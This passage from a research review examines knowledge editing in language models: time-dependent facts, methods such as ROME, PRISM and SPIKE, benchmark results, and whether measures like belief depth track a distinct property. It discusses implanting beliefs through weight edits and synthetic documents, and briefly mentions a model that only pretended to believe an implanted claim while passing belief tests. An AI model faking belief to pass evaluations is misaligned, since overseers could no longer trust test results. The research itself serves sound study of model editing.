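If the subject's representation is nearly the same for every year, this is a problem for editors that change the MLP at the subject's last token. Let *k*<sub>new</sub> be the key for "In 2025, the president of the United States" and *k*<sub>old</sub> the key for the same words with 2023. An edit adds Δ*W* to the matrix, and the changes it makes to the two outputs can differ only by

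$$\|\Delta W k_{\text{new}} - \Delta W k_{\text{old}}\| \;\le\; \|\Delta W\| \cdot \|k_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{old}}\|$$

When the keys are almost equal, the last factor is close to zero, and both dates receive nearly the same change.

The two-dimensional edit from the account of ROME illustrates this. It replaced the value (2, 0), which led to "Biden", with (0, 3), which leads to "Trump", for the key (1, 0). Let that be the key for 2025, and suppose that the prompt about 2023 has the slightly different key (0.99, 0.1). Before the edit, this second key returned (1.98, 0.1), close to the value for "Biden". Afterwards it returns

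$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.99 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3.07 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is almost exactly the value for "Trump". The edit was meant for 2025 and has changed the answer for 2023 as well.

A stronger conclusion, which Huang and colleagues don't draw, is that no change to that matrix, however large, can give the subject different values for different dates if the date comes after the subject. A left-to-right model computes each token's hidden state from that token and the ones before it, so a date after the subject can't affect the subject's key. People often put the date last, as in "Who was president of the United States in 2023?" Changing the year to 2025 leaves the subject's key the same, so the matrix gives the same value for both years.

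Huang and colleagues call the bound a geometric limit and say it is exactly why METO fails. This goes too far, for three reasons.

When the date comes first, the keys are similar but not equal. Two vectors of the same length with a cosine similarity of 0.97 still differ by about a quarter of that length. (Huang and colleagues measured the similarity of hidden states, from which the keys are computed, so the figure for the keys may be somewhat different.) A large enough Δ*W* can magnify this difference. In the toy example, the matrix

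$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 19.8 \\ 3 & -28.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

returns (0, 3) for the 2025 key and the original (1.98, 0.1) for the 2023 key, so it separates the two dates perfectly. But the key for France, (0, 1), now returns (19.8, −28.7) instead of (0, 1). The bound allows such an edit, and what rules it out in practice is the damage to other facts.

The bound also applies only to changes at the subject's position. An editor could instead change what the model computes at the date or at the end of the prompt, where the computation differs between the two questions.

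Finally, the model doesn't need a separate value for each answer. Later layers combine what they get from the subject with the date, so a single value could lead to "Biden" with one date and "Trump" with another. Huang and colleagues base their method on this possibility.

### One value for both answers

PRISM Edit searches for a single vector that works for every date. ROME's search considers only the new answer, while PRISM looks for the adjustment δ to the hidden state at the subject's last token that minimises

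$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bare}} + \Omega(\delta)$$

Each *L* is the negative log-probability of the right answer to one prompt. For the presidency, the right answers are "Trump" after a prompt dated 2025, "Biden" after one dated 2023, and "Trump" after one with no date. The last term, Ω, keeps the adjustment small and limits its effect on other answers. PRISM then writes the result into several MLP layers, using the kind of projection that AlphaEdit uses to protect existing facts.

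Huang and colleagues first tested whether a vector like this can make the model give the right answers. For 100 records, they inserted one directly into the hidden state at layer 8 without changing any weights. The model then answered all three prompts correctly in 98 per cent of cases. With a vector optimised only for the new answer, it did so in 1 per cent of cases, because it gave the new answer for the old date too. Later layers can therefore produce either answer from the same vector, depending on the date, provided the vector was optimised for both.

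TimeConflict, the dataset built for the main tests, contains 22,708 changes of fact from Wikidata that took effect in 2023 or later. In one record, Olivia Chow succeeds John Tory as mayor of Toronto. A second, fictional version replaces the successor with a random person, here Thomas Müller, so that the model can't have learned the answer beforehand. A model passes if its written answer contains the right name.

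The table shows results, in percentages, on 1,000 real changes. "Both right" means the model gave the new answer for the new date and the old answer for the old date.

| Model | Old answer known before editing | Both right, AlphaEdit | Both right, PRISM | Undated question, AlphaEdit | Undated question, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 (8B) | 15.7 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 34.1 | 61.7 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 7.4 | 95.3 | 97.7 | 48.0 | 91.2 |
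| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1.9 | 6.7 | 47.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.8 | 19.2 | 41.2 | 22.5 | 70.5 |

On LLaMA-3, PRISM got both answers right in 37.4 per cent of records. AlphaEdit was the best of the other weight editors, at 19.4 per cent, followed by METO at 13.1. With fictional successors, PRISM's score fell to 22.8 per cent and AlphaEdit's to 6.5.

GRACE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, did far better than any of them when questions used the exact wording of the edits. It got both answers right in 93.5 per cent of LLaMA-3 records. But on reworded questions it did no better than the unedited model, as expected from its earlier results on paraphrases.

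The first column of the table shows that LLaMA-3 gave the right historical answer in only 15.7 per cent of cases before editing. After editing with PRISM, it did so in 60.8 per cent, so PRISM must have taught the model most of this history as part of the edit. That is useful to an operator who has the old facts, but it doesn't show that an edit preserves what the model already knew about the past.

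The other methods also received the old fact, as a separate edit. AlphaEdit's historical score of 49.6 per cent on LLaMA-3 therefore can't be compared with ROME's 2.41 per cent on AToKe, where the editor received only the new fact.

PRISM got the new answer right for the new date in 59.2 per cent of LLaMA-3 records. If success on one date had nothing to do with success on the other, both answers would be right in

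$$0.592 \times 0.608 \approx 36.0\%$$

of records, close to the observed 37.4. For AlphaEdit the same calculation gives 21.6 per cent, against an observed 19.4. PRISM's advantage thus comes mainly from getting each answer right more often. There is little sign that a record with one right answer is especially likely to have the other.

PRISM leads on undated questions because it trains on the undated prompt, as Huang and colleagues point out, while the other methods don't control the model's default answer. When they removed the undated-prompt term from the training objective in a test on 100 records, PRISM's score on undated questions fell from 74 to 39 per cent. The term also makes "Trump" the permanent default, which will be wrong after the next handover, a problem shared by any edit that stores an undated answer.

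GPT-J's results count against the claim that separate edits must fail. After AlphaEdit made two separate edits at a place where the model barely distinguishes the dates, the model still gave both answers correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. Perhaps the two edits produced a compromise vector from which GPT-J's later layers could get either answer. Huang and colleagues describe similar GPT-J scores on another test set as saturated, and mention the model's relatively weak handling of time as a possible factor. AlphaEdit was less robust than PRISM, scoring 63 to 67 per cent on reworded dated questions compared with 91 to 92. On GPT-2 XL, however, the same two edits mostly made the model give the new answer for both dates.

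Huang and colleagues also looked at why PRISM fails, using 100 records from a version of CounterFact that they had added dates to. In 25 of the 26 failures, the vector would have worked if inserted directly into the hidden state, so the problem came from writing it into the weights along with 99 others. When an edit failed, the model usually lost the new answer rather than the old one. Such failures might be more common in a set with many edits to the same subject, because those edits share a key.

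One problem with TimeConflict is that it includes relations in which a new fact doesn't replace the old one, such as awards received, participants in an event and significant events. These three make up 105 of the 1,000 records. Someone who wins a second award still has the first, so a model that names the earlier award in answer to an undated question is marked wrong for a true statement. The records also give exact days, but the main experiments used only years. Finally, every edit has one old answer and one new one, so nobody yet knows whether a single vector could hold a longer sequence, such as the US presidents Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again.

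### Looking up the date

SPIKE, a method from Zhao and colleagues, edits a model's hidden states at the start and end dates in the prompt as well as at the subject. For each edit, it computes small changes to these states and stores them in a table under the subject, relation and dates, without changing the model's weights. When a question matches an entry, SPIKE adds the stored changes as the model runs. Otherwise, the original model answers.

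If the exact date isn't in the table, SPIKE tries a coarser one, going from 20 January 2025 to January 2025 and then to 2025. At each step, it requires a closer match between the relation in the question and the one in the table, to make up for the less precise date.

On the 467 filtered MTKE records, SPIKE answered 85.01 per cent of historical questions correctly, compared with 26.55 per cent for the best METO combination. On current facts, SPIKE scored 84.37 per cent, while ROME with METO scored 91.22 per cent. When the old and new facts were dated with different precision, such as one to the year and the other to the day, SPIKE scored 80.66 per cent on historical questions and 75.69 per cent on current facts.

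GPT-J knew all of this history beforehand, so these scores measure preservation, unlike PRISM's. But SPIKE preserves the past largely by leaving it to the original model. A version without the changes at the dates still scored 82.66 per cent on history, while its score on current facts fell to 50.11 per cent. SPIKE is closer to the external memories than to the weight editors, and like the external memories, it depends on recognising the question. Its published matching procedure extracts a date from the question, but undated questions have no date to extract.

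Changes to layers 25 to 27 of GPT-J's 28 worked best. After changes to layers 6 to 8, the model often named one of the two office-holders but for the wrong period. This fits the idea that dates take effect in the later layers, and suggests that the layers usually edited are a poor choice for dated facts.

Even a question about an exact date can have two correct answers. In one MTKE example, the question is who was president on 20 January 2025 and the answer given is Biden, though the benchmark's own notation starts Trump's term on that day. Both men held the office that day because the handover takes place at noon.

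### Leaving the history in the model

An operator who supplies a new fact in a document instead of editing the model relies on the model to keep the document separate from what it has learned about the past. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well unedited models do this. It asked 15 models dated questions about countries, companies, athletes and organisations, with and without a passage about a later period. For example, one question asked who was president on 11 July 2007, and the passage supplied with it was an accurate text about Trump's election in November 2024.

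| Model | No passage | Passage about a later fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.95 | 57.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.28 | 61.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.49 | 26.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.37 | 10.77 |
| Phi-4 | 47.76 | 9.96 |

The first column, in per cent, shows that the models' weights hold only part of the history. Models did best on heads of state, averaging about 80 per cent when the question gave a whole period, and worst on organisations, at 26 per cent. The second column shows that models can lose correct answers about the past when given a true document about the present. Llama 3.1 8B lost more than three quarters of its correct answers this way, though its weights did not change.

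When Zhu and colleagues also removed the dates from the passages, GPT-4o answered only 45.9 per cent of questions correctly, and the share of answers it took from the passage rose from 14.6 to 39.6 per cent. So a document about a new president should give the date he took office. In a more realistic test, where the system retrieved passages from Wikipedia, GPT-4o's score fell less, to 63.6 per cent, apparently because many of the passages were irrelevant and so less misleading. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle such passages better.

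### What happens after training on documents

A search found no tests of synthetic document finetuning on dated questions. This gap is significant because documents can easily describe a handover and give its date. Slocum and colleagues found that consistency helps, as does stating the new belief directly in the documents. A universe context that says Trump succeeded Biden on 20 January 2025 seems a natural way to teach both presidents' terms, but it is unclear whether a model trained on such documents can tell which president was in office on a given date.

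Related work on training mostly tests the new facts. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trains models on synthetic news articles about invented events from 2030 to 2035, then trains them to prefer correct answers to bad ones. The bad answers include the outdated one where a fact has changed. This suits questions about the present, but it could also make the old answer less likely in questions about the past, unless some training examples ask about earlier dates. The test questions are all about the new events and cover single facts, chains of facts and the effects of events.

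*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) describes a method called CODE that teaches a model how one fact replaced another, instead of only the new fact. With CODE, LLaMA-3.1 correctly answered up to 85.3 per cent of the multi-step questions in MQuAKE-T. Those questions are about the situation after each change, so the score doesn't show whether the model could still answer for an earlier year.

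*Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) comes closest to testing training on dated facts. It uses 5,324 facts that changed between 2001 and 2023. One is the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur, who was Mauricio Pochettino until 2019, José Mourinho in 2020 and Antonio Conte from 2021. The training material was short questions and answers rather than documents. One part covered recent facts without giving a year, and the other covered the whole history with the year given.

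With one version of this training, accuracy on past years rose from 40 to 99 per cent. But on facts of the same kind that the training left out, the model lost about 25 per cent of the past-year answers it had originally got right. Accuracy on facts from other sources, such as CounterFact, did not decline. Training a model on a new president and the dates of earlier ones may therefore preserve that history but make the model worse at recalling who held other posts.

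## Does a new measure of belief show a new thing?

Researchers have several times changed what they measure in edited models. They first counted how often a model gave the new answer. They then added questions about what follows from the edit (portability), tests of how well an implanted fact holds up in use and under challenge (belief depth), and questions about earlier dates (temporal consistency). Models that did well on the older measures often did badly on the newer ones. These results do not necessarily mean that the newer measures found something in the models besides a belief, such as a depth of belief or a temporal consistency.

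But researchers may only have found stricter ways to measure what they were already measuring. The scientific object of an investigation is the thing it is about, and an operationalisation is the procedure a study uses to measure that object. Different procedures can measure the same object, as mercury and electronic thermometers both measure temperature. Reliability and belief depth are clearly different operationalisations, but it is harder to tell whether they measure different objects.

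If temporal consistency is a separate property from having correct beliefs about both 2023 and 2025, researchers should look for the part of a model that produces it and for edits that improve it alone. If it isn't, an edit that leaves both beliefs correct is enough.

### One concept for each measure

The physicist Percy Bridgman gave the most radical answer in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), where he held that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this view, which became known as operationalism, someone who measures in a different way has a different concept and, strictly speaking, should give it a different name. Bridgman came to this view after reaching pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. The existing gauges broke down at such pressures, so he had to keep devising new ways to measure them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's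 *Operationalism* (2009) recounts.

Bridgman's main example was length. A builder measures a house by laying a rod along it repeatedly. A surveyor measures a large piece of land by sighting along beams of light and calculating from the angles, which assumes that light travels in straight lines. A rod can't measure the distance to a star at all. People call all of these lengths because the results agree, within experimental error, where two procedures overlap. He accepted this agreement as a practical reason to keep one name, but not as proof that the procedures measure the same thing.

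Operationalism is most convincing as a rule about the burden of proof. Two procedures may well measure the same thing, but whoever claims so has to show it. In editing research, this rule would have prevented the common mistake of inferring a belief from a single test. Suppose a model completes "The president of the United States is" with "Trump". Saying that it now believes Trump is president assumes that it would also pass tests with free answers, inferences and dated questions, which nobody has tried yet. Length measurements made with rods and with light beams agree where both methods can be used, but reliability and portability scores often disagree, so an operationalist has good reason to give reliability and portability separate names.

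Examining operations can also reveal that a concept is missing a part. Judging whether two events are simultaneous takes an observer, and the result depends on how the observer is moving. Before Einstein, physicists left out the observer and treated simultaneity as a relation between the two events alone. Bridgman thought they could have seen that the observer's motion might matter before any experiment, by examining how they made such judgements. The fact triple is missing a date in a similar way. Adding the date gives a better description of what a model can believe, but it doesn't introduce a second kind of believing.

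### Why the rule is too generous

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that operationalism would multiply concepts endlessly and defeat one of the aims of science, a simple and unified account of what we observe. This would happen quickly in editing research. Yang, Sun and colleagues moved from the usual test to a strict one in four steps, giving five tests in all. An operationalist would have to recognise five concepts of a successful edit, and another for every new wording of the instructions.

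Donald Gillies raised a different problem. If a procedure defines its own concept, it can't fail to measure that concept, so researchers can't ask whether the procedure is valid, which they need to do. Teacher forcing, for instance, can give half marks to a model that still names the old president, so it is a bad way to find out whom the model would name. A strict operationalist couldn't call this a flaw and would have to say that teacher forcing perfectly measures some other concept.

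Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his claim about synonymy went too far when taken out of context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later generation of psychologists treated operational definitions as provisional tools that didn't have to capture the whole meaning of a concept. This milder version is hard to object to, but it doesn't imply that a new measure brings a new concept. The strict version implies this only because of how it defines concepts, so every measure would get its own concept even if they all responded to exactly the same state of the model.

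### Measuring what no single test defines

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave psychologists a much-needed account of how a test could fail to measure what it was meant to. A construct, as the paper uses the term, is an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists postulate in people and expect to show up in their test performance. No single test or behaviour defines it. To show that a test has construct validity, researchers have to gather evidence that it measures the construct and not something else.

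In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that scores also correlate with how tense students seem to their friends (0.45) and with how much electric shocks disrupt their thinking (0.55). Scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition interpretation. The case for anxiety rests on all these results, including the lack of correlation with things that theory does not link to anxiety.

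A new measure can replace the one that people first used to judge it. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted mercury thermometers at first because the readings roughly matched what they felt. But thermometers gave steadier results, people used them to find regularities in melting points and gas pressure, and the readings eventually fitted into a theory of moving molecules. Today, if a thermometer reading conflicts with how hot something feels, we trust the thermometer. People were measuring temperature all along, but touch turned out to be a poor guide to it. Tests of what an edited model does with a fact could replace reliability in the same way, without anyone having discovered a new thing to measure.

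Cronbach and Meehl also warn against reading too much into disagreement between tests. When two tests that should agree do not, either test may be faulty, or the construct may be poorly conceived, and the correlation between the tests alone can't show which.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies this tradition to language models and compares three accounts of what makes a test valid:

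- On the causal account, the construct must really exist and must cause the differences in scores.
- On the inferential account, the evidence must support whatever people conclude from the scores.
- On the nomological account, which goes back to Cronbach and Meehl, the construct gets its meaning from a network of relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour, and the scores must fit that network.

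Freiesleben prefers the nomological account because it is hard to show that anything inside a model corresponds to an ability as broad as reasoning. He notes that researchers have had more success tracing narrow behaviours, such as those connected with particular places. Beliefs about single facts are also narrow, so the causal account may be easier to satisfy for them than for reasoning.

On the nomological account, most new measures of editing add to the description of an old construct. If a model believes that Trump is president, it should name him in its own words, work out who the president's wife is, and rely on the fact in tasks that don't mention it. These relations are part of what we mean by the belief, so a low portability score shows that the model only partly has it. To introduce a new construct, researchers would have to describe its place in the network, including relations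 that belief does not have. Even in psychology, few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, although many use their term, as Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*.

### Agreement and separation

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the general idea into a procedure. Every test score, they argued, reflects both the trait that a test is meant to measure and the method it uses. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same trait or just because both are questionnaires. To separate these effects, researchers have to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. There are four requirements:

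1. Different methods for the same trait should agree reasonably well.
2. They should agree better than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also agree better than measures of different traits that use the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

Meeting the first requirement gives convergent evidence, and meeting the other three gives discriminant evidence. Campbell and Fiske found that many published tests failed these requirements, including one for social intelligence. Three of its parts, which tested memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at least as strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with a part of a general mental alertness test that used a similar method. The scores gave no evidence that the new test measured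 a separate trait.

Researchers could apply the same check to belief depth. For example, a researcher could edit 500 facts and measure how strongly the model holds each one before and after it reads an argument against the fact. The first measurement is "belief" and the second is "depth". The researcher would take each measurement in two ways, from the model's written answers and from a probe of its hidden states. If depth is separate from belief, the two measures of depth should agree better with each other than either does with belief. If written depth correlates at 0.3 with probed depth but at 0.7 with written belief, depth fails the check, as social intelligence did.

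A model that was only pretending to believe a claim about honey has already passed four tests of implanted beliefs.

### From a changed score to a new object

The same edited weights can get nearly full marks on one measure and almost none on another. In Hase, Hofweber and colleagues' artificial world, the edited model was right about the targeted facts and almost never about the facts that depended on them. ROME's scores on current and historical facts were nearly as far apart. What follows from such a gap can be set out in four steps:

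1. The model has the same weights during both tests.
2. The scores differ, so the difference comes from what the tests ask.
3. Whatever the model can or can't do on the newer test was already true of it before anyone wrote that test.
4. The newer score therefore tells researchers something they didn't know about the model, but the gap alone gives them no reason to think they have found a new object.

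By this argument, a claim to have found a new thing needs more evidence than a low score on a new test. The old and new tests could still measure different things, just as a ruler and a set of scales measure a brick's length and weight.

Comparing two editors can help show whether two measures capture different things. Suppose that both measures depend on a single quantity *q*, and that neither score ever falls as *q* rises. If editor A scores higher than editor B on one measure, A must have more of *q*, so it can't score lower than B on the other. The table applies this test to results from earlier experiments, given in per cent.

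| What the two measures test | Editor | One measure | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new fact, by the usual test and by a strict one | ROME | 98.5 | 55.6 |
| | WISE | 90.8 | 10.8 |
| The current fact and the historical one | ROME with METO | 91.2 | 19 |
| | SPIKE | 84.4 | 85.0 |

In the top half, both scores drop on the strict test, WISE's by 80 points, but ROME stays ahead. One quantity could explain this if the strict test requires more of it. In the bottom half, ROME with METO is ahead on current facts but far behind on historical ones. No single quantity could explain that reversal, so the two editors differ in at least two ways.

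A reversal can still come from the method of testing. GRACE beat WISE on the usual test but lost on the strict one, apparently because GRACE depends on the exact wording of the question. Both tests check for the same new fact, so there is no second belief to find. Campbell and Fiske want more than one method for each trait for this reason. If a reversal disappears when the tester rewords the questions, the wording caused it.

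Interventions provide stronger evidence if they change one score but not the other. Switching off Park, Yoon and colleagues' two temporal heads, for example, made the right answers to dated questions less probable but hardly affected answers about facts that never change. But the dated questions were harder to begin with, so any slight damage to the model might show up there first. An intervention that harmed answers about unchanging facts but not dated ones would rule out this explanation.

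SPIKE avoids that problem because its two scores started out almost equal. Without its changes at the dates, its score on current facts fell sharply while its score on historical facts hardly moved. But SPIKE leaves much of the history to the original model and supplies the current fact from a table, so it makes sense that one score can fall without the other. A model that believes one thing about 2023 and another about 2025 has two ordinary beliefs about different years.

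If a measure shows something new, it should also allow predictions that the old concept could not make. If temporal consistency were a separate property, a model that gave the right answer for one date should be more likely to give the right answer for the other. But with PRISM Edit and AlphaEdit on LLaMA-3, both answers were right about as often as they would be if the two were independent. These averages cover many kinds of fact and could hide a connection within some of them, but they don't support treating consistency as more than two separate answers.

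The mechanism that applies a date to a fact is a better candidate for something new. Tracing and the experiments on attention heads suggest that models handle dates partly in later layers, separate from the early layers where they recall facts about the subject. If so, damaging that mechanism should make a model confuse dates for unedited facts as well as edited ones. The old concept of believing a triple doesn't predict this confusion.

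### When different results did lead to new concepts

One argument for taking new measures more seriously is that science has sometimes advanced by treating a disagreement between measures as a discovery. Einstein's procedure for measuring the length of a moving object gives the same result as a measuring rod carried on board when the object is at rest, but a different one when it moves fast. Physicists accepted two concepts of length, connected by the equations of relativity, rather than calling one of the procedures inaccurate. Cronbach and Meehl likewise recommend studying the correlations between tests, because these often suggest useful ways to divide a construct into parts.

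*Measuring the Nonexistent* (Zhao, 2023) cites the philosopher Eran Tal's argument that when procedures give different results, the evidence often doesn't settle whether some are inaccurate or they measure different things. If researchers had to prove that something existed before they could call a test of it valid, they might never start.

Zhao proposes judging whether a test is valid before asking whether the thing it measures exists. A company doesn't need a theory of satisfaction to find out whether a customer survey helps it improve its service and profits. Once several tests have proved useful for their purposes, researchers can look for a theory that explains why. If that theory explains enough, they can then decide whether the things it mentions exist. By this standard, a test whose questions specify dates is valid for an operator whose users ask about the past, whether or not temporal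 consistency is a real thing.

A measure can also change a concept without showing anything new. In the nineteenth century, campaigners argued that wives who ran a household deserved a share of its property because they contributed labour to it. According to Zhao, counting housework as labour changed what people understood labour to be, rather than correcting a miscount. Researchers who decide that an edit succeeds only if the model still knows the past facts similarly change the idea of a successful edit. They can have excellent reasons, but those reasons concern what people need from models.

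Zhao's proposal therefore gives more support for using new measures than for claiming that they reveal new objects. It lets researchers use a test early, but leaves the claim that the test's object exists until last and requires the most evidence for it. The proposal also gives a reason to distrust old measures. Organisations tend to reuse existing data because new data costs money, so arbitrary early choices can shape all later work. CounterFact and zsRE store facts as triples without dates, which may be one of these choices.

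### Is there one belief to measure?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to say a model believes something. In 2024, the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. It should be accurate about what the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it.

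The probe that Wang, Griffin and colleagues used on implanted facts does well on some of these. They built it from translations, but it also worked on statements about cities and numbers, which is evidence of accuracy and some uniformity. But reading a state with a probe doesn't show that the model uses that state to answer. To show that, researchers would have to change the state and see whether the answers change. And when the implanted fact is false, they have to check the probe's accuracy on other facts, because a correct reading of what the model believes would disagree with the world.

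In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether a single number can predict what a model does. They do not examine the model's internal states. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they collected 16 responses: one numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

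Many of the decisions were the same problem in different forms. A model might have to act if the probability was above one third, treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or decide whether to take a bet that wins two points or loses one. To maximise the expected result, it should act when the probability is above one third in all three.

Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has one degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, for each case. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they write the probability of a yes (*a<sub>j</sub>* = 1) as

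$$\operatorname{logit} P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, *z*/(1 − *z*). Each decision has its own α and β, but all 16 responses share the same *z*. Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. If β is 1 and α is log 2, the model says yes half the time when *z* is one third. When *z* is 0.6, the odds of 1.5 double to 3, and it says yes 75 per cent of the time.

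They then inferred *z* from some responses to a case and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons in the right order, where guessing would get half. Less capable models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other responses together.

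This is close to the test needed for belief depth, because all 16 responses concerned the same unknown. Portability and dated questions are about other facts, each of which would have its own *z*, so a low score on them doesn't show that a belief has two dimensions. Belief depth is about one claim in different circumstances. If *z* and a second number for each implanted claim together predicted how the model behaved under challenge better than *z* alone, depth would be more than strength of belief.

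A single disagreement between answers isn't enough to show that they measure different things. Claude 3.5 Haiku used an implanted cubic law of gravity to solve a problem but rejected it when shown the real law. A single value of *z* could explain both answers. Suppose *z* for the cubic law was 0.4, and the model uses a law in a calculation whenever *z* is above 0.2 but endorses one in a direct comparison only when *z* is above 0.5. To rule out this kind of explanation, researchers would need to test many implanted claims and find some that the model used more but endorsed less than others.

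Smolin and Wilder didn't test edited models, and their cases were about uncertain matters that a model has to judge from a description, not facts stored in its weights. They also found that beliefs can shift while a model reasons. When two models reasoned about the same case several times and stated a probability each time, typically about half of the variation in those probabilities depended on the preceding reasoning. An edited belief may therefore vary between conversations even though the weights stay the same.

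Some people who implant facts in models doubt that there is any single belief to measure. They think models have only a collection of belief-like tendencies, which may not agree. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still refuse to call *z* a belief. They claim that the idea predicts behaviour, mainly for highly capable models. Most of the editing experiments used older models with between 1.5 and 8 billion weights, and the sceptic's description may fit those better.

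If so, some of the gaps between editing scores were there before anyone edited anything, as GPT-J's difficulty in combining unedited facts suggests.
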